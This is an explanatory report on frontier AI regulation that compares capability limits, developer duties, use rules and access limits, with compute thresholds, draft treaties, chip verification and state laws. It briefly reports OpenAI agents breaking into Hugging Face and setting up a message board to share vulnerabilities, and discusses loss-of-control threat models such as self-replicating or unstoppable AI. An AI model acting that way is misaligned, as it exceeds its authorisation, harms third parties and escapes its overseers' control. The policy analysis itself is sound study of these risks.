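# Regulating AI by limiting its capabilities or by requiring safety and transparency from developers

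## What can be regulated: ability, development, use and access

AI regulation consists of laws and official rules on how companies build, release and use AI systems. Much of it covers familiar products such as hiring software and medical devices. A narrower dispute concerns the most capable general-purpose systems, which write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Some people want governments to forbid systems above a certain level of ability. Others would let companies build what they like, provided they test it, secure it and disclose what they find. The European Union, California and New York have roughly followed this second approach so far. A third group would punish harmful uses without restricting development.

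A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the set of frontier models keeps changing. *What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) listed seven in May 2026, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek, and several already have successors. Lawmakers need a more stable criterion, and most have chosen training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, such as a single addition or multiplication. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York use 10^26, which is a hundred million billion billion operations.

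Crossing one of these thresholds brings duties but does not make the model unlawful. A legislature could, however, ban models above the same threshold. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary". The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) sets no threshold and defines frontier AI by its capabilities. That definition adapts better to changes in the technology, but a developer about to start training cannot be sure whether it will apply.

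### From training to release

Developers make a frontier model in stages, and a rule can apply at each. In pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) using a very large body of text, images or audio. A limit on compute would apply at this stage, before there is a product to inspect. In post-training, developers refine the model with worked examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, alternating this with testing until they are satisfied with the results. A duty to test for dangerous abilities would apply at this stage, as would an order to stop.

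The developer then adds filters, tools and an interface, and may use the system inside the company before any customer sees it. Rules on security and monitoring can cover that internal use. Customers of a closed model send their requests to computers that the developer or its partners control, so the developer can refuse a request or cut off a customer's access. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it. Once copies have spread, neither the developer nor a government can recall them, so the model itself can be regulated only before its weights are published. After that, governments can regulate only the conduct of the people who run it.

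Laws that apply only from release would miss much of what happens during training and internal use. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) expect any dangerous properties to arise during training. They also describe a developer that privately runs a powerful model to make money on financial markets, or that builds new models with one whose aims have drifted from the developer's. Outsiders would see little of this, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that public knowledge of internal use is especially limited. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, while it hardened its research environments and expanded monitoring. The background to this included early evidence about the hacking skill of Astra, a model no customer had yet used, according to Campus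 Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

### Four kinds of rule

A *capability limit* forbids building, training or running an AI system above a stated level of ability, or of a proxy for ability such as compute. A *developer duty* governs how a company builds and releases AI, for example by requiring testing, a published safety plan or incident reports, but doesn't limit how capable the AI can be. A *use rule* governs what people may use AI for, regardless of what the system can do. An *access limit* governs who may use a given model or ability.

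Everyday talk about "what AI may do" doesn't distinguish capability limits from rules about use. A capability limit is like an engine limiter, which caps how fast a car can go, whereas a use rule is like a legal speed limit. "AI may not break into computers" could mean that AI must be unable to do this or that using it this way is illegal, and the two call for different inspectors, evidence and defendants.

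Safeguards blur the line further, because a model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. In August 2026 OpenAI offered vetted security professionals a more permissive version of its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The permissive version responded to 95% of test requests for advanced cybersecurity work, such as chaining exploits together, and ordinary Sol responded to 1.5%, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Those figures measure how often each version responds, not how skilled it is. A law against models that "can" write attack code would therefore have to specify which version the inspector tests, since ordinary Sol would look nearly harmless and the permissive version would fail. For open-weight models the tester should assume the permissive case, because anyone who holds the weights can train many of the refusals away.

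### Means, results and management

Rules also differ in when government intervenes in a company's work. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish rules on means, results and management. A rule on means specifies the technology a company must use or the steps it must follow. A rule on results sets an outcome the company must reach or avoid and leaves the method open. A rule on management requires the company to study its own risks and plan how to control them.

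American meat inspection shows why governments turn to management rules. Inspectors used to check carcasses by sight and smell, which does not reveal microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards in their own processes and the points where they could control each one. Plants must set a limit at each point, monitor it, and record what they do when something exceeds it. They don't need advance approval for their plans to do this, but inspectors can read the plans and records, and can later find a plant in violation because its plan was inadequate.

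The choice among these instruments depends on what officials can find out and at what cost. Rules on results suit problems where government can measure the outcome cheaply. Rules on means suit an industry whose firms are similar and whose technology changes little. Where neither condition is met, Coglianese and Lazer see the best case for management rules, though they warn that "good management" is itself hard to define. In *Leashes, not guardrails*, Coglianese and Crum (2025) put AI in this group. They note that an AI-assisted braking system can take the same test as any other brakes, but a general-purpose model has too many uses for a uniform test. This argument is convincing for AI as a whole but weaker against a rule aimed at one named ability, since a test of hacking skill need not cover everything else a model does. Coglianese and Crum themselves accept fixed rules for well-specified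 dangers.

The four kinds of AI rule do not fit neatly into this scheme. A capability limit that names a forbidden ability is a rule on results, measured by how the model performs in a test. A compute cap looks like a rule on means, because it restricts an input. But Coglianese and Lazer count carbon dioxide as a measurable result even where nobody installs a detector, because regulators can calculate emissions from what goes into the process. By the same reasoning, a compute cap would also count as a rule on results if compute determined ability as reliably as those inputs determine emissions. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that it does, because many models now perform better when they get more computing power during use, which a count of training operations leaves out.

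Developer duties are mostly rules on management. The EU's AI Act requires a "continuous iterative process" of risk management for high-risk AI, though it also contains a rule on means, which covers the statistical properties of training data. If a disclosure duty is meant to make managers attend to their own risks, Coglianese and Lazer class it as an elementary management rule; if it is meant to inform the public, disclosure is itself the goal. They also describe a Massachusetts law that requires heavy users of toxic chemicals to write plans for using less, but does not require them to follow those plans. Any law that requires AI companies to write safety plans also has to settle whether the companies must follow them.

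Rules on use come in all three forms. The EU's ban on social scoring regulates conduct directly, while liability for damage regulates results. A 2025 Texas bill, HB 1709, would have applied management regulation to users instead of developers by requiring businesses to write risk management plans and impact assessments for AI that affects access to jobs, loans or health care. Rules on use are therefore not always light. An access limit is a rule on means when the law sets who qualifies and what proof they need, and a rule on management when the law requires the developer to devise its own vetting.

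### One ability under four rules

A software vulnerability is a flaw that lets an outsider crash a program, read its data or take over the machine, and an exploit is a way of using that flaw. In April 2026 Anthropic disclosed that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, nearly all without human steering. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security; a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times; and several flaws in the core of Linux that the model combined to gain complete control of a machine. Anthropic attributes this skill to the model's strength in coding and reasoning. The same skill can help people find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports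 that by early June roughly fifty partner organisations had used the model to find more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws.

A capability limit might forbid any model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems unaided. The developer must test for this skill during training, and must stop training or weaken the model if the skill appears. People can use weaker models freely, but nobody can use this one, including those who defend hospitals and banks. Unlike rules on use or access, the limit ensures that thieves can't steal the ability from that developer and customers can't misuse it. How much the limit weakens the model in other ways depends on how far hacking can be separated from programming. If the skill grows out of general coding ability, removing it probably makes the model worse at programming too. A limit set too low leaves old flaws unfixed for somebody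 else to find. If the limit is set too high, or the test misses the skill, the dangerous model is legal and the rule offers no further protection.

Under a developer duty, the same model may be built and sold, but the developer has to test it, record the findings, protect the weights, add safeguards and report serious incidents. OpenAI did much of this under its own safety framework, a written plan for finding and reducing severe risks. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra could find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It was the company's first model rated Critical, a level that required stronger safeguards during development and before release. Two days later, the company released the model broadly as GPT-6 Astra with added protections, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026).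 Under a developer duty, users may do whatever the safeguards allow. Too heavy a duty causes delay and paperwork, but if the duty is too light or the safeguards fail, a very large number of people have the ability and the developer may have broken no law.

A use rule places no duties on the developer before release. Users may search their own software for flaws, or a client's with permission, but commit an offence if they break into anyone else's. This restricts honest users very little, unless legislators draft the offence so broadly that it covers researchers who probe a product to warn its maker. The greater weakness is that courts act after the damage, and the attacker may be abroad or unknown. Some attacks also happen without any person choosing to carry them out. In 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios reported that two OpenAI employees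 later said the agents had created a message board where they left information about vulnerabilities. In such a case, a hacking ban written for users has no obvious defendant except the developer.

An access limit requires the developer to check who wants access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* is an example, although it is a company policy and not a law. Individuals with proof of identity can apply for access for defensive work such as analysing malware. Only organisations can apply for offensive testing, with up to 75 approved users, and they must provide evidence such as professional certificates or past test reports. A third tier, for testing systems like power grids and interbank transfers, allows up to 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. The program also limits use by forbidding extortion, election interference and mass destruction of data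 in every tier.

An impostor who passes vetting gets the model's full ability, while a defender who fails or never applies has requests refused. Filters can also affect people whose work has nothing to do with security. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might slow or stop unrelated work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Vetting also requires a closed model, because nobody can vet the users of weights that anyone can download.

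There are four main positions on how to use these rules. Supporters of capability limits think some abilities are too dangerous for anyone to build until developers can reliably control them, and want the law to forbid them. Supporters of developer duties think nobody yet knows where to set a limit, and want the law to make companies test, secure and disclose whatever they build. Supporters of use rules think harm comes from what people do with AI, and want the law to punish harmful uses and leave development unrestricted. Supporters of a combination want duties to apply all the time and limits to apply when there is evidence of severe danger, including a government's power to stop the training, internal use or release of a particular model.

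## The case for limiting what AI systems are able to do

People who want a legal ceiling on AI's abilities mostly share one argument:

1. AI systems may soon have abilities that could cause harm nobody can undo.
2. No known safeguard is reliable enough to make those abilities safe.
3. The harm could begin before a company releases anything, while it is training a model or using it internally.
4. Governments should therefore forbid anyone to build systems with those abilities until reliable safeguards exist.

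In principle, the ban would end once the safeguards are in place. Most of its supporters would keep today's AI products and encourage specialised tools for medicine and science.

### How well the premises hold up

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out the argument in most detail in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They expect advanced AI to make cyberattacks, biological weapons and mass surveillance easier, but think humanity can probably survive such catastrophes. They consider a loss of control to artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to be irreversible. Such systems might kill people to prevent them from building competitors, or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal.

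This narrows the first premise considerably. A model that breaks into computers can do enormous damage, but people can repair software, and the same skill helps them find the flaws, as it did for Anthropic's partners. Biological weapons are a harder case, because a cheap attack may have no affordable defence. Even where defence eventually wins, Scher and colleagues expect a period when AI can attack systems that people haven't yet secured.

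The evidence for loss of control is mostly expert opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most gave a lower figure, and nobody has a track record of forecasting such outcomes. But the case for limits doesn't depend on a high probability. The nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents that are hundreds of times less likely and far less deadly. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred has reason to accept a burdensome ban, provided it would work, but at one in a million there is very little reason to accept one.

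The claim about safeguards has better support. On 29 November 2026, the two leaders of Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, wrote to the prime minister that there is no known method "for ensuring that an AI model consistently acts as its developers intend". They added that no reliable evidence suggests present techniques can make more capable systems safe, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that the institute also sees "significant limitations" in current safety methods. This lack of evidence does not prove that the techniques will fail, but supporters of a ban think developers should have to produce the evidence before they build.

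Some AI companies hope to use AI to do the missing safety research. If that works, a short pause might be enough. Scher and colleagues answer that systems able to solve the safety problem may already be dangerous, and that earlier systems may be too weak or too untrustworthy to help. They also point out that no company has published a detailed plan for this. These are good reasons not to rely on automated safety research, though it might still succeed.

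The premise about timing rests on how easily people can copy a finished model. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. The weights of the largest open models take up about one terabyte and fit on a portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves copies and saved versions on many machines, so a company that deleted a dangerous model in good faith might be unable to prove to a foreign government that every copy was gone. Barnett therefore considers it much easier to prevent the training than to contain the resulting model.

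OpenAI's experience with Astra fits this premise, since the model's hacking skill reached the company's Critical level before any customer had used it. It fits the conclusion less well, because OpenAI finished the model and released it with added protections. People who favour placing duties on developers can cite the same episode.

Barnett's ban would also cover AI that could help build a directly harmful model, or that someone could modify to do so, because his definition of "catastrophically dangerous" includes both. AI that does AI research would fall under this definition, and companies are already some way towards building it. Faisal reports Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of its research and development work. A ban on the likely builders of superintelligence would therefore affect products that companies are working on now.

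Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion holds only if legislators can describe the forbidden ability before a system has it and the ban reaches everyone who could build such a system. The main proposals differ in how fully they address these two conditions.

### Four proposals

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done safely and kept under control, and until the public strongly supports it. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published the statement on 22 October 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). By July 2026 it had more than 71,000 signatures.

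*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists signatories ranging from the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. Such a broad group could sign the statement partly because it sets no measurable limit and doesn't specify who would judge that a consensus exists. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called it "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures.

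The institute released an American poll alongside it, in which 64% of respondents thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. The figures don't quite support that, because a person can reject the status quo and still want something milder than a ban. In the same poll, 73% wanted robust regulation, which could equally mean testing and disclosure.

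A month earlier, two other non-profit groups had launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025) at the United Nations. More than 300 prominent people and over 90 organisations, including the Chinese AI developer Z.ai, have signed it. They ask governments to agree on enforceable international prohibitions by the end of 2026. The organisers endorse no particular red line and leave the definitions to scientists and diplomats, but they give examples of limits on how AI is used and on how it behaves.

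The examples of "red lines" on how AI is used include letting AI launch nuclear weapons and using it for mass surveillance. A government could ban all the listed uses without restricting how capable AI becomes. Two of the four examples on AI behaviour concern only release or deployment, so a company could still build and keep attack software that could disrupt critical infrastructure, or systems that help people make weapons of mass destruction. The other two are the only ones that would forbid development. They cover AI that can copy or significantly improve itself without human authorisation, and AI that people cannot shut down immediately after losing control of it. A government could therefore support "red lines" without accepting any limit on capabilities.

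Anthony Aguirre, the Future of Life Institute's executive director, has proposed specific limits on AI capabilities. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he argues that the danger comes from combining three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope), and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). A self-driving car is autonomous but narrow, while a modest digital assistant may be autonomous and general without being very capable. Aguirre uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems that have all three properties at or above the level of top human performance.

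In the chapter *How to not build AGI*, Aguirre proposes banning superintelligence and managing AGI more strictly. The ban would cap the total computation used to produce any AI output at 10^27 FLOP and the speed of any system at 10^20 FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations per second, so the speed cap equals roughly 100,000 of them working at full capacity. Companies would have to report any model above 10^25 FLOP or 10^18 FLOP per second.

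Aguirre admits that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk, and that caps this high would probably not prevent a disruptive AGI. He relies on liability to prevent one. A company whose system combined all three properties would be liable for any harm the system caused, even without proof of fault, and victims could recover the full sum from any one of the companies responsible. In some cases executives would face criminal charges, and a judge could halt work that endangered the public. A developer could avoid these rules by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or controllable.

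Tiered licences would follow, with the lowest tier requiring only that a company notify the regulator and the highest requiring quantitative guarantees of safety and control before development starts. These licences are closer to a true capability limit than liability is, because liability by itself forbids nothing. Aguirre hopes that companies facing liability will choose not to build full AGI, which would have the effect of a capability limit without a regulator having to define the capability exactly. But a company might build it anyway if it were confident in its own safety work or expected to go bankrupt before paying damages.

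The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues is much stricter. It would prohibit any new training run above 10^24 FLOP and any run above 10^23 FLOP that further trains an existing model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the developer uses only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty's technical body could exempt activities such as medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even above the ceiling.

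| Training compute | What would apply, or already applies | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | Approval and monitoring of new training | Scher and colleagues |
| 10^23 FLOP | Ban on further training of existing models | Scher and colleagues |
| 10^24 FLOP | Ban on new training | Scher and colleagues |
| 10^25 FLOP | Extra duties; reporting | EU law; Aguirre |
| 10^26 FLOP | Developer duties | California and New York |
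| 10^27 FLOP | Ban | Aguirre |

The two bans set compute limits a thousandfold apart. The treaty's ceiling is one-tenth of the EU's threshold, while Aguirre's cap is ten times the level at which California's duties begin. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the treaty's ceiling by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues set it that low because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same compute.

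They estimate this improvement at about threefold a year. At that rate, a model trained at the ceiling three years from now would match one that takes 2.7 × 10^25 FLOP to train today, which is above the EU's threshold. Barnett cites estimates from threefold to sixtyfold. Models could therefore keep becoming more capable under a fixed compute ceiling, so the treaty also restricts research into more capable general-purpose AI. Its drafters concede that banning research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They think there are only thousands or tens of thousands of relevant researchers, so governments could check compliance through interviews and whistleblowers. They expect the halt to last for decades if necessary, until safety researchers have a record of solving such problems over several years.

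### Measurable precursors

These numbers address a legal problem that the shorter statements leave out. Katalina, a lawyer turned AI safety researcher, described it in *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome* (2025). If a law forbids "AI that could lead to human extinction", a prosecutor can't show that a system belongs in this category until the catastrophe has happened, when no court would be left to hear the case. Law can tolerate vague categories such as murder and manslaughter because society survives an occasional wrong verdict. Society might not survive a mistake in applying an AGI ban, so the ban must name earlier conditions that an inspector can observe.

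Katalina also expects companies to exploit any vagueness, as multinationals do when they stay just inside the tax code but avoid most of the tax legislators meant them to pay. An AGI ban could fail in the same way if it were modelled on the prohibitions in the EU's AI Act, which forbid companies to sell or use certain systems, such as those for social scoring. Companies may still build such systems internally, and the main penalty for breaking the rules is a fine. Katalina would make companies strictly liable for the dangerous precursor itself, just as export-control law holds a company liable for shipping restricted software without a licence, whatever its intentions.

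The model here is nuclear arms control, where negotiators worked with quantities instead of trying to ban "weapons that might end humanity". These included 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, and a zero-yield limit on nuclear tests. The comparison is looser than Katalina suggests. Inspectors use the plutonium and uranium figures to decide how much missing material would matter, and no treaty makes it illegal to possess those amounts. The missile figures belong to an export-control arrangement between governments. The nuclear case does support the more modest point that inspectors need units they can count.

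Scher and colleagues' draft treaty defines superintelligence by outcome, as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is the kind of definition Katalina warns against. The next clause avoids the problem by presuming that anyone who trains above the limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. An inspector then only has to count operations, rather than prove what the system could do.

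Katalina calls compute caps blunt, predicts that company lawyers will find ways around them, and suggests that the forbidden precursors should instead be abilities such as autonomous replication, acquiring resources at scale or systematic deception. Scher and colleagues would also prefer to regulate abilities, but they chose compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

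This leaves supporters of capability limits with a difficult choice about what to measure. If harm can begin during training, a test that works only on a trained model may come too late. Compute is known in advance, but the ability a given amount produces changes every year, so a FLOP is a far less stable unit than a kilogram of plutonium. The best available answer is probably to combine a compute ceiling that applies before training with ability tests during it. The draft treaty takes a similar approach. Its technical body can demand saved copies of a model during an approved run and order a pause if the test results are worrying.

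### What governments could lose by waiting

A government that accepts all this but waits for clearer signs of danger could lose the means to restrain AI later. In a paper published in August 2026, Barnett identifies fifteen ways this could happen and rates five of them as almost impossible to reverse: continued progress in algorithms, new and more efficient ways of building AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of one that can survive and spread without human help.

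Most of the fifteen developments would let people build dangerous AI without large, visible data centres. Smugglers and ordinary buyers spread chips to places where inspectors won't find them. Researchers learn to train one model across many small sites. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips required, in the extreme case to a single consumer graphics card. Each development makes the others worse, because an undeclared stock of chips becomes more dangerous as the number needed for training falls. Politics may also prevent limits on AI, if economies come to depend on ever better AI or AI companies gain enough influence to block restrictions.

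Barnett's recommendations are far milder than a ban. Governments would track existing AI chips, require new ones to report their location, keep chip manufacturing concentrated in a few places and pay for research into monitoring. Companies would have to report their models' abilities and any serious incidents. Someone who thinks a capability limit is unjustified today could support all of these measures in case a limit is needed later.

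Barnett argues that governments should act early because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance. But the same reasoning would have supported acting five years ago and will support acting next year, whatever the evidence by then. It is much more persuasive for preparations that sacrifice little than for a ban that sacrifices a lot, because a government considering such a ban needs some idea of what it gains by acting now. The tools for enforcing limits also have other uses, since a state that can locate every large cluster of chips and see what it is computing has considerable power over its citizens and companies.

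### What happens to a country that stops alone

The objection that most influences governments is that a country can't remove a dangerous ability from the world by capping only its own developers, because rivals can still build it. The country gives up the economic and military benefits, and it falls further behind the more strictly it enforces the cap. A foreign company then builds the first superintelligence under foreign law, perhaps with less care.

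Supporters of limits largely accept this as an argument against one country acting alone. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the US paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the US and China agreed to pause, another country might catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a ban must be global, so the dispute is over whether one is achievable.

Whether countries would agree to limit AI depends partly on what their leaders expect from superintelligence. If they expect it to give its owner a decisive advantage, each country does better by building it whatever the other does, and a treaty would require both to act against their interests. If they expect to lose control of it, each would prefer that nobody build it and mainly needs to know that the other has stopped. Aguirre's plan assumes that the United States and China will each decide against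 superintelligence for their own reasons, then use an agreement to reassure each other. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough to do this in mid-2025.

If governments had the will to limit AI capabilities, the concentrated supply of advanced chips would help them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, reports that many steps in producing these chips depend on only one to three companies, whereas each item on the international control list for nuclear equipment has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield proposes that an international agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), certify each country's regulation of frontier AI, and that only certified countries be allowed to import the best chips. Countries would then join to get the chips, even if they cared little about the risk.

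This reply is less convincing for China than for most countries. China is the main target of existing American chip controls, and its consent is essential to any global limit. Withholding chips may slow Chinese developers, but it gives Beijing a reason to build its own supply, which would leave it with less to gain from certification. Belfield also assumes that frontier AI will keep requiring enormous amounts of compute, and says the scheme would be much less useful if that changes.

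Verification is the most developed part of the case. Under the draft treaty, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared facilities, and would update its register of them at least every 90 days. Such a cluster cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own one. Running at full speed, it would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to reach the forbidden 10^24. Anyone cheating would need far more chips, or a way to link many small clusters secretly.

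Inspectors would use satellite images and electricity records to find large data centres, and sales records to trace where chips went. Belfield describes a proposal in which auditors send mathematical challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run can't answer in time, and the auditor learns nothing else about what its owner is computing. Barnett would also have chips report their location, and considers it essential that this reporting is always on, since owners could otherwise switch it off before moving the chips.

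There are serious gaps in the means of verifying a treaty. Barnett notes that monitoring devices are still only prototypes and demonstrations, while a treaty between rivals needs devices that can withstand attack by a state. Governments may refuse to admit foreign inspectors to military data centres or secret research programmes. If no device is trusted, the fallback is to switch chips off and have the other side's inspectors confirm it, but then the chips can't be used for lawful purposes either. Checking research would be harder still, because new ideas can't be detected from electricity use.

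The record of arms control gives some reason to think inspections can work. The US and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. Under the START I treaty of 1991, they carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years, despite deep distrust. The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities. Scher and colleagues also cite a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have, the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which the great powers scrapped dozens of large warships. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave that treaty.

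Scher and colleagues say that precedents show such agreements are possible, not that this one would succeed. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is still widely thought worthwhile, even though India, Pakistan and Israel built nuclear weapons outside it and North Korea left it and did the same. On MIRI's premises, however, a single breach of a superintelligence treaty could kill everyone. Its drafters therefore provide for enforcement that begins with diplomacy and sanctions and may escalate to disrupting a country's AI development. Barnett accepts that this might require military force in extreme cases. Such a treaty would carry some risk of war over a data centre, which should be weighed against the risk it is meant to prevent.

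### Diplomacy in late 2026

No major diplomatic initiative of recent months contains a capability limit. China's draft export controls of October 2026 come closest to regulating the technology itself. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), they cover 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters, but not access through websites or apps. In this report's terms the controls are an access limit, because they restrict what companies may send abroad but leave them free to build more capable systems at home.

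The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November, is a set of voluntary commitments for developers. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. They set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but Google, Meta, the US and China did not.

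Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, within a year (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). Governments would still have to negotiate its contents. His timetable also runs well past the end-of-December deadline in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, and no binding agreement is in place.

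Britain's proposal is more specific. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants to use the country's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the Prime Minister's Office, lists four guardrails: AI does what people want, and people can step in when it goes wrong; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check developers' work; and AI serves beneficial purposes and stays out of the hands of bad actors. The second and third are duties for developers, and the fourth combines rules on use and access.

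The effect of the guardrail on control depends on how literally governments take it. Burnham's own advisers have told him that nobody can ensure a model consistently acts as its developers intend. If governments made that kind of control a legal condition for building frontier AI, no developer could currently meet it, and the compact would amount to a ban. Burnham has not proposed this. He has asked companies to be open and offered them the AI Security Institute's help with testing, and the institute will publish proposed international standards for discussion.

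Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the British plan needs the support of the US and China. So far the two have agreed on much less. In 2024 their presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, which limits how AI is used rather than what it is able to do. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI at a summit in 2026, according to the organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. MIRI's draft would make the US and China the founding members of its executive council, each with a veto.

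## The case for safety and transparency duties on developers

Supporters of developer duties see the thousandfold gap between Aguirre's compute cap and the one in MIRI's draft treaty as a sign that nobody yet knows where to set a limit. They accept that some abilities may be dangerous, but think the companies that build frontier models hold most of the evidence about which ones are, and can keep it private unless the law requires them to share it. They think the law should first require that disclosure, and meanwhile hold each company to the safety plan it has written.

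*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani and colleagues, makes the fullest argument for this position. Governor Gavin Newsom requested the report in September 2024, the same month he vetoed SB 1047, a stricter AI bill. Bommasani and colleagues endorse no particular law and describe their approach as "trust but verify".

Bommasani and colleagues argue that nobody can evaluate an AI model as rigorously as medicine tests a drug in randomised trials. Lawmakers would wait too long if they held out for that standard of proof, so the paper would let them rely on simulations, forecasts and the history of other industries, as well as on harms that have already happened. Because large gaps would remain, it also recommends "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce evidence for later rules, such as a duty to report accidents. If several companies reported the same kind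 of failure, a legislature could use those reports to justify a limit.

Bommasani and colleagues also find that the industry has no settled norms on disclosure. Outsiders know little about how developers acquire data, secure their models, test them before release or track their effects afterwards. A company's own account may be incomplete, so Bommasani and colleagues want ways to check it, including protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside researchers who test models. They draw partly on the history of consumer products. Tobacco manufacturers, for example, had internal research on the dangers of smoking long before they admitted them.

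Bommasani and colleagues favour acting early because they think early choices shape a technology for a long time, as they did with the internet. MIRI's researchers could make the same argument for a ban. The two groups differ over which mistake is worse. An unnecessary disclosure duty takes some of companies' staff time and a legislature can repeal it, while an unnecessary capability ceiling withholds whatever the forbidden models would have produced. But if some harms are irreversible, a duty that turns out to be too weak is worse than either, so the case for learning before setting limits depends on having time to learn.

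### Which laws are in force

Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. It took effect on 1 January 2026 (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). New York's Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and a much-changed final version in March 2026. That version takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

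Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The House passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5 (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). The act also takes effect on 1 January 2027, although some of its duties start a year later. As of December 2026, California's is the only one of the three laws in force.

Federal law could still displace all of these state laws. In December 2025 President Trump told agencies to challenge state AI laws that impede a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The White House has also proposed a statute that would override state AI laws. That proposal had not become law by July 2026, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).

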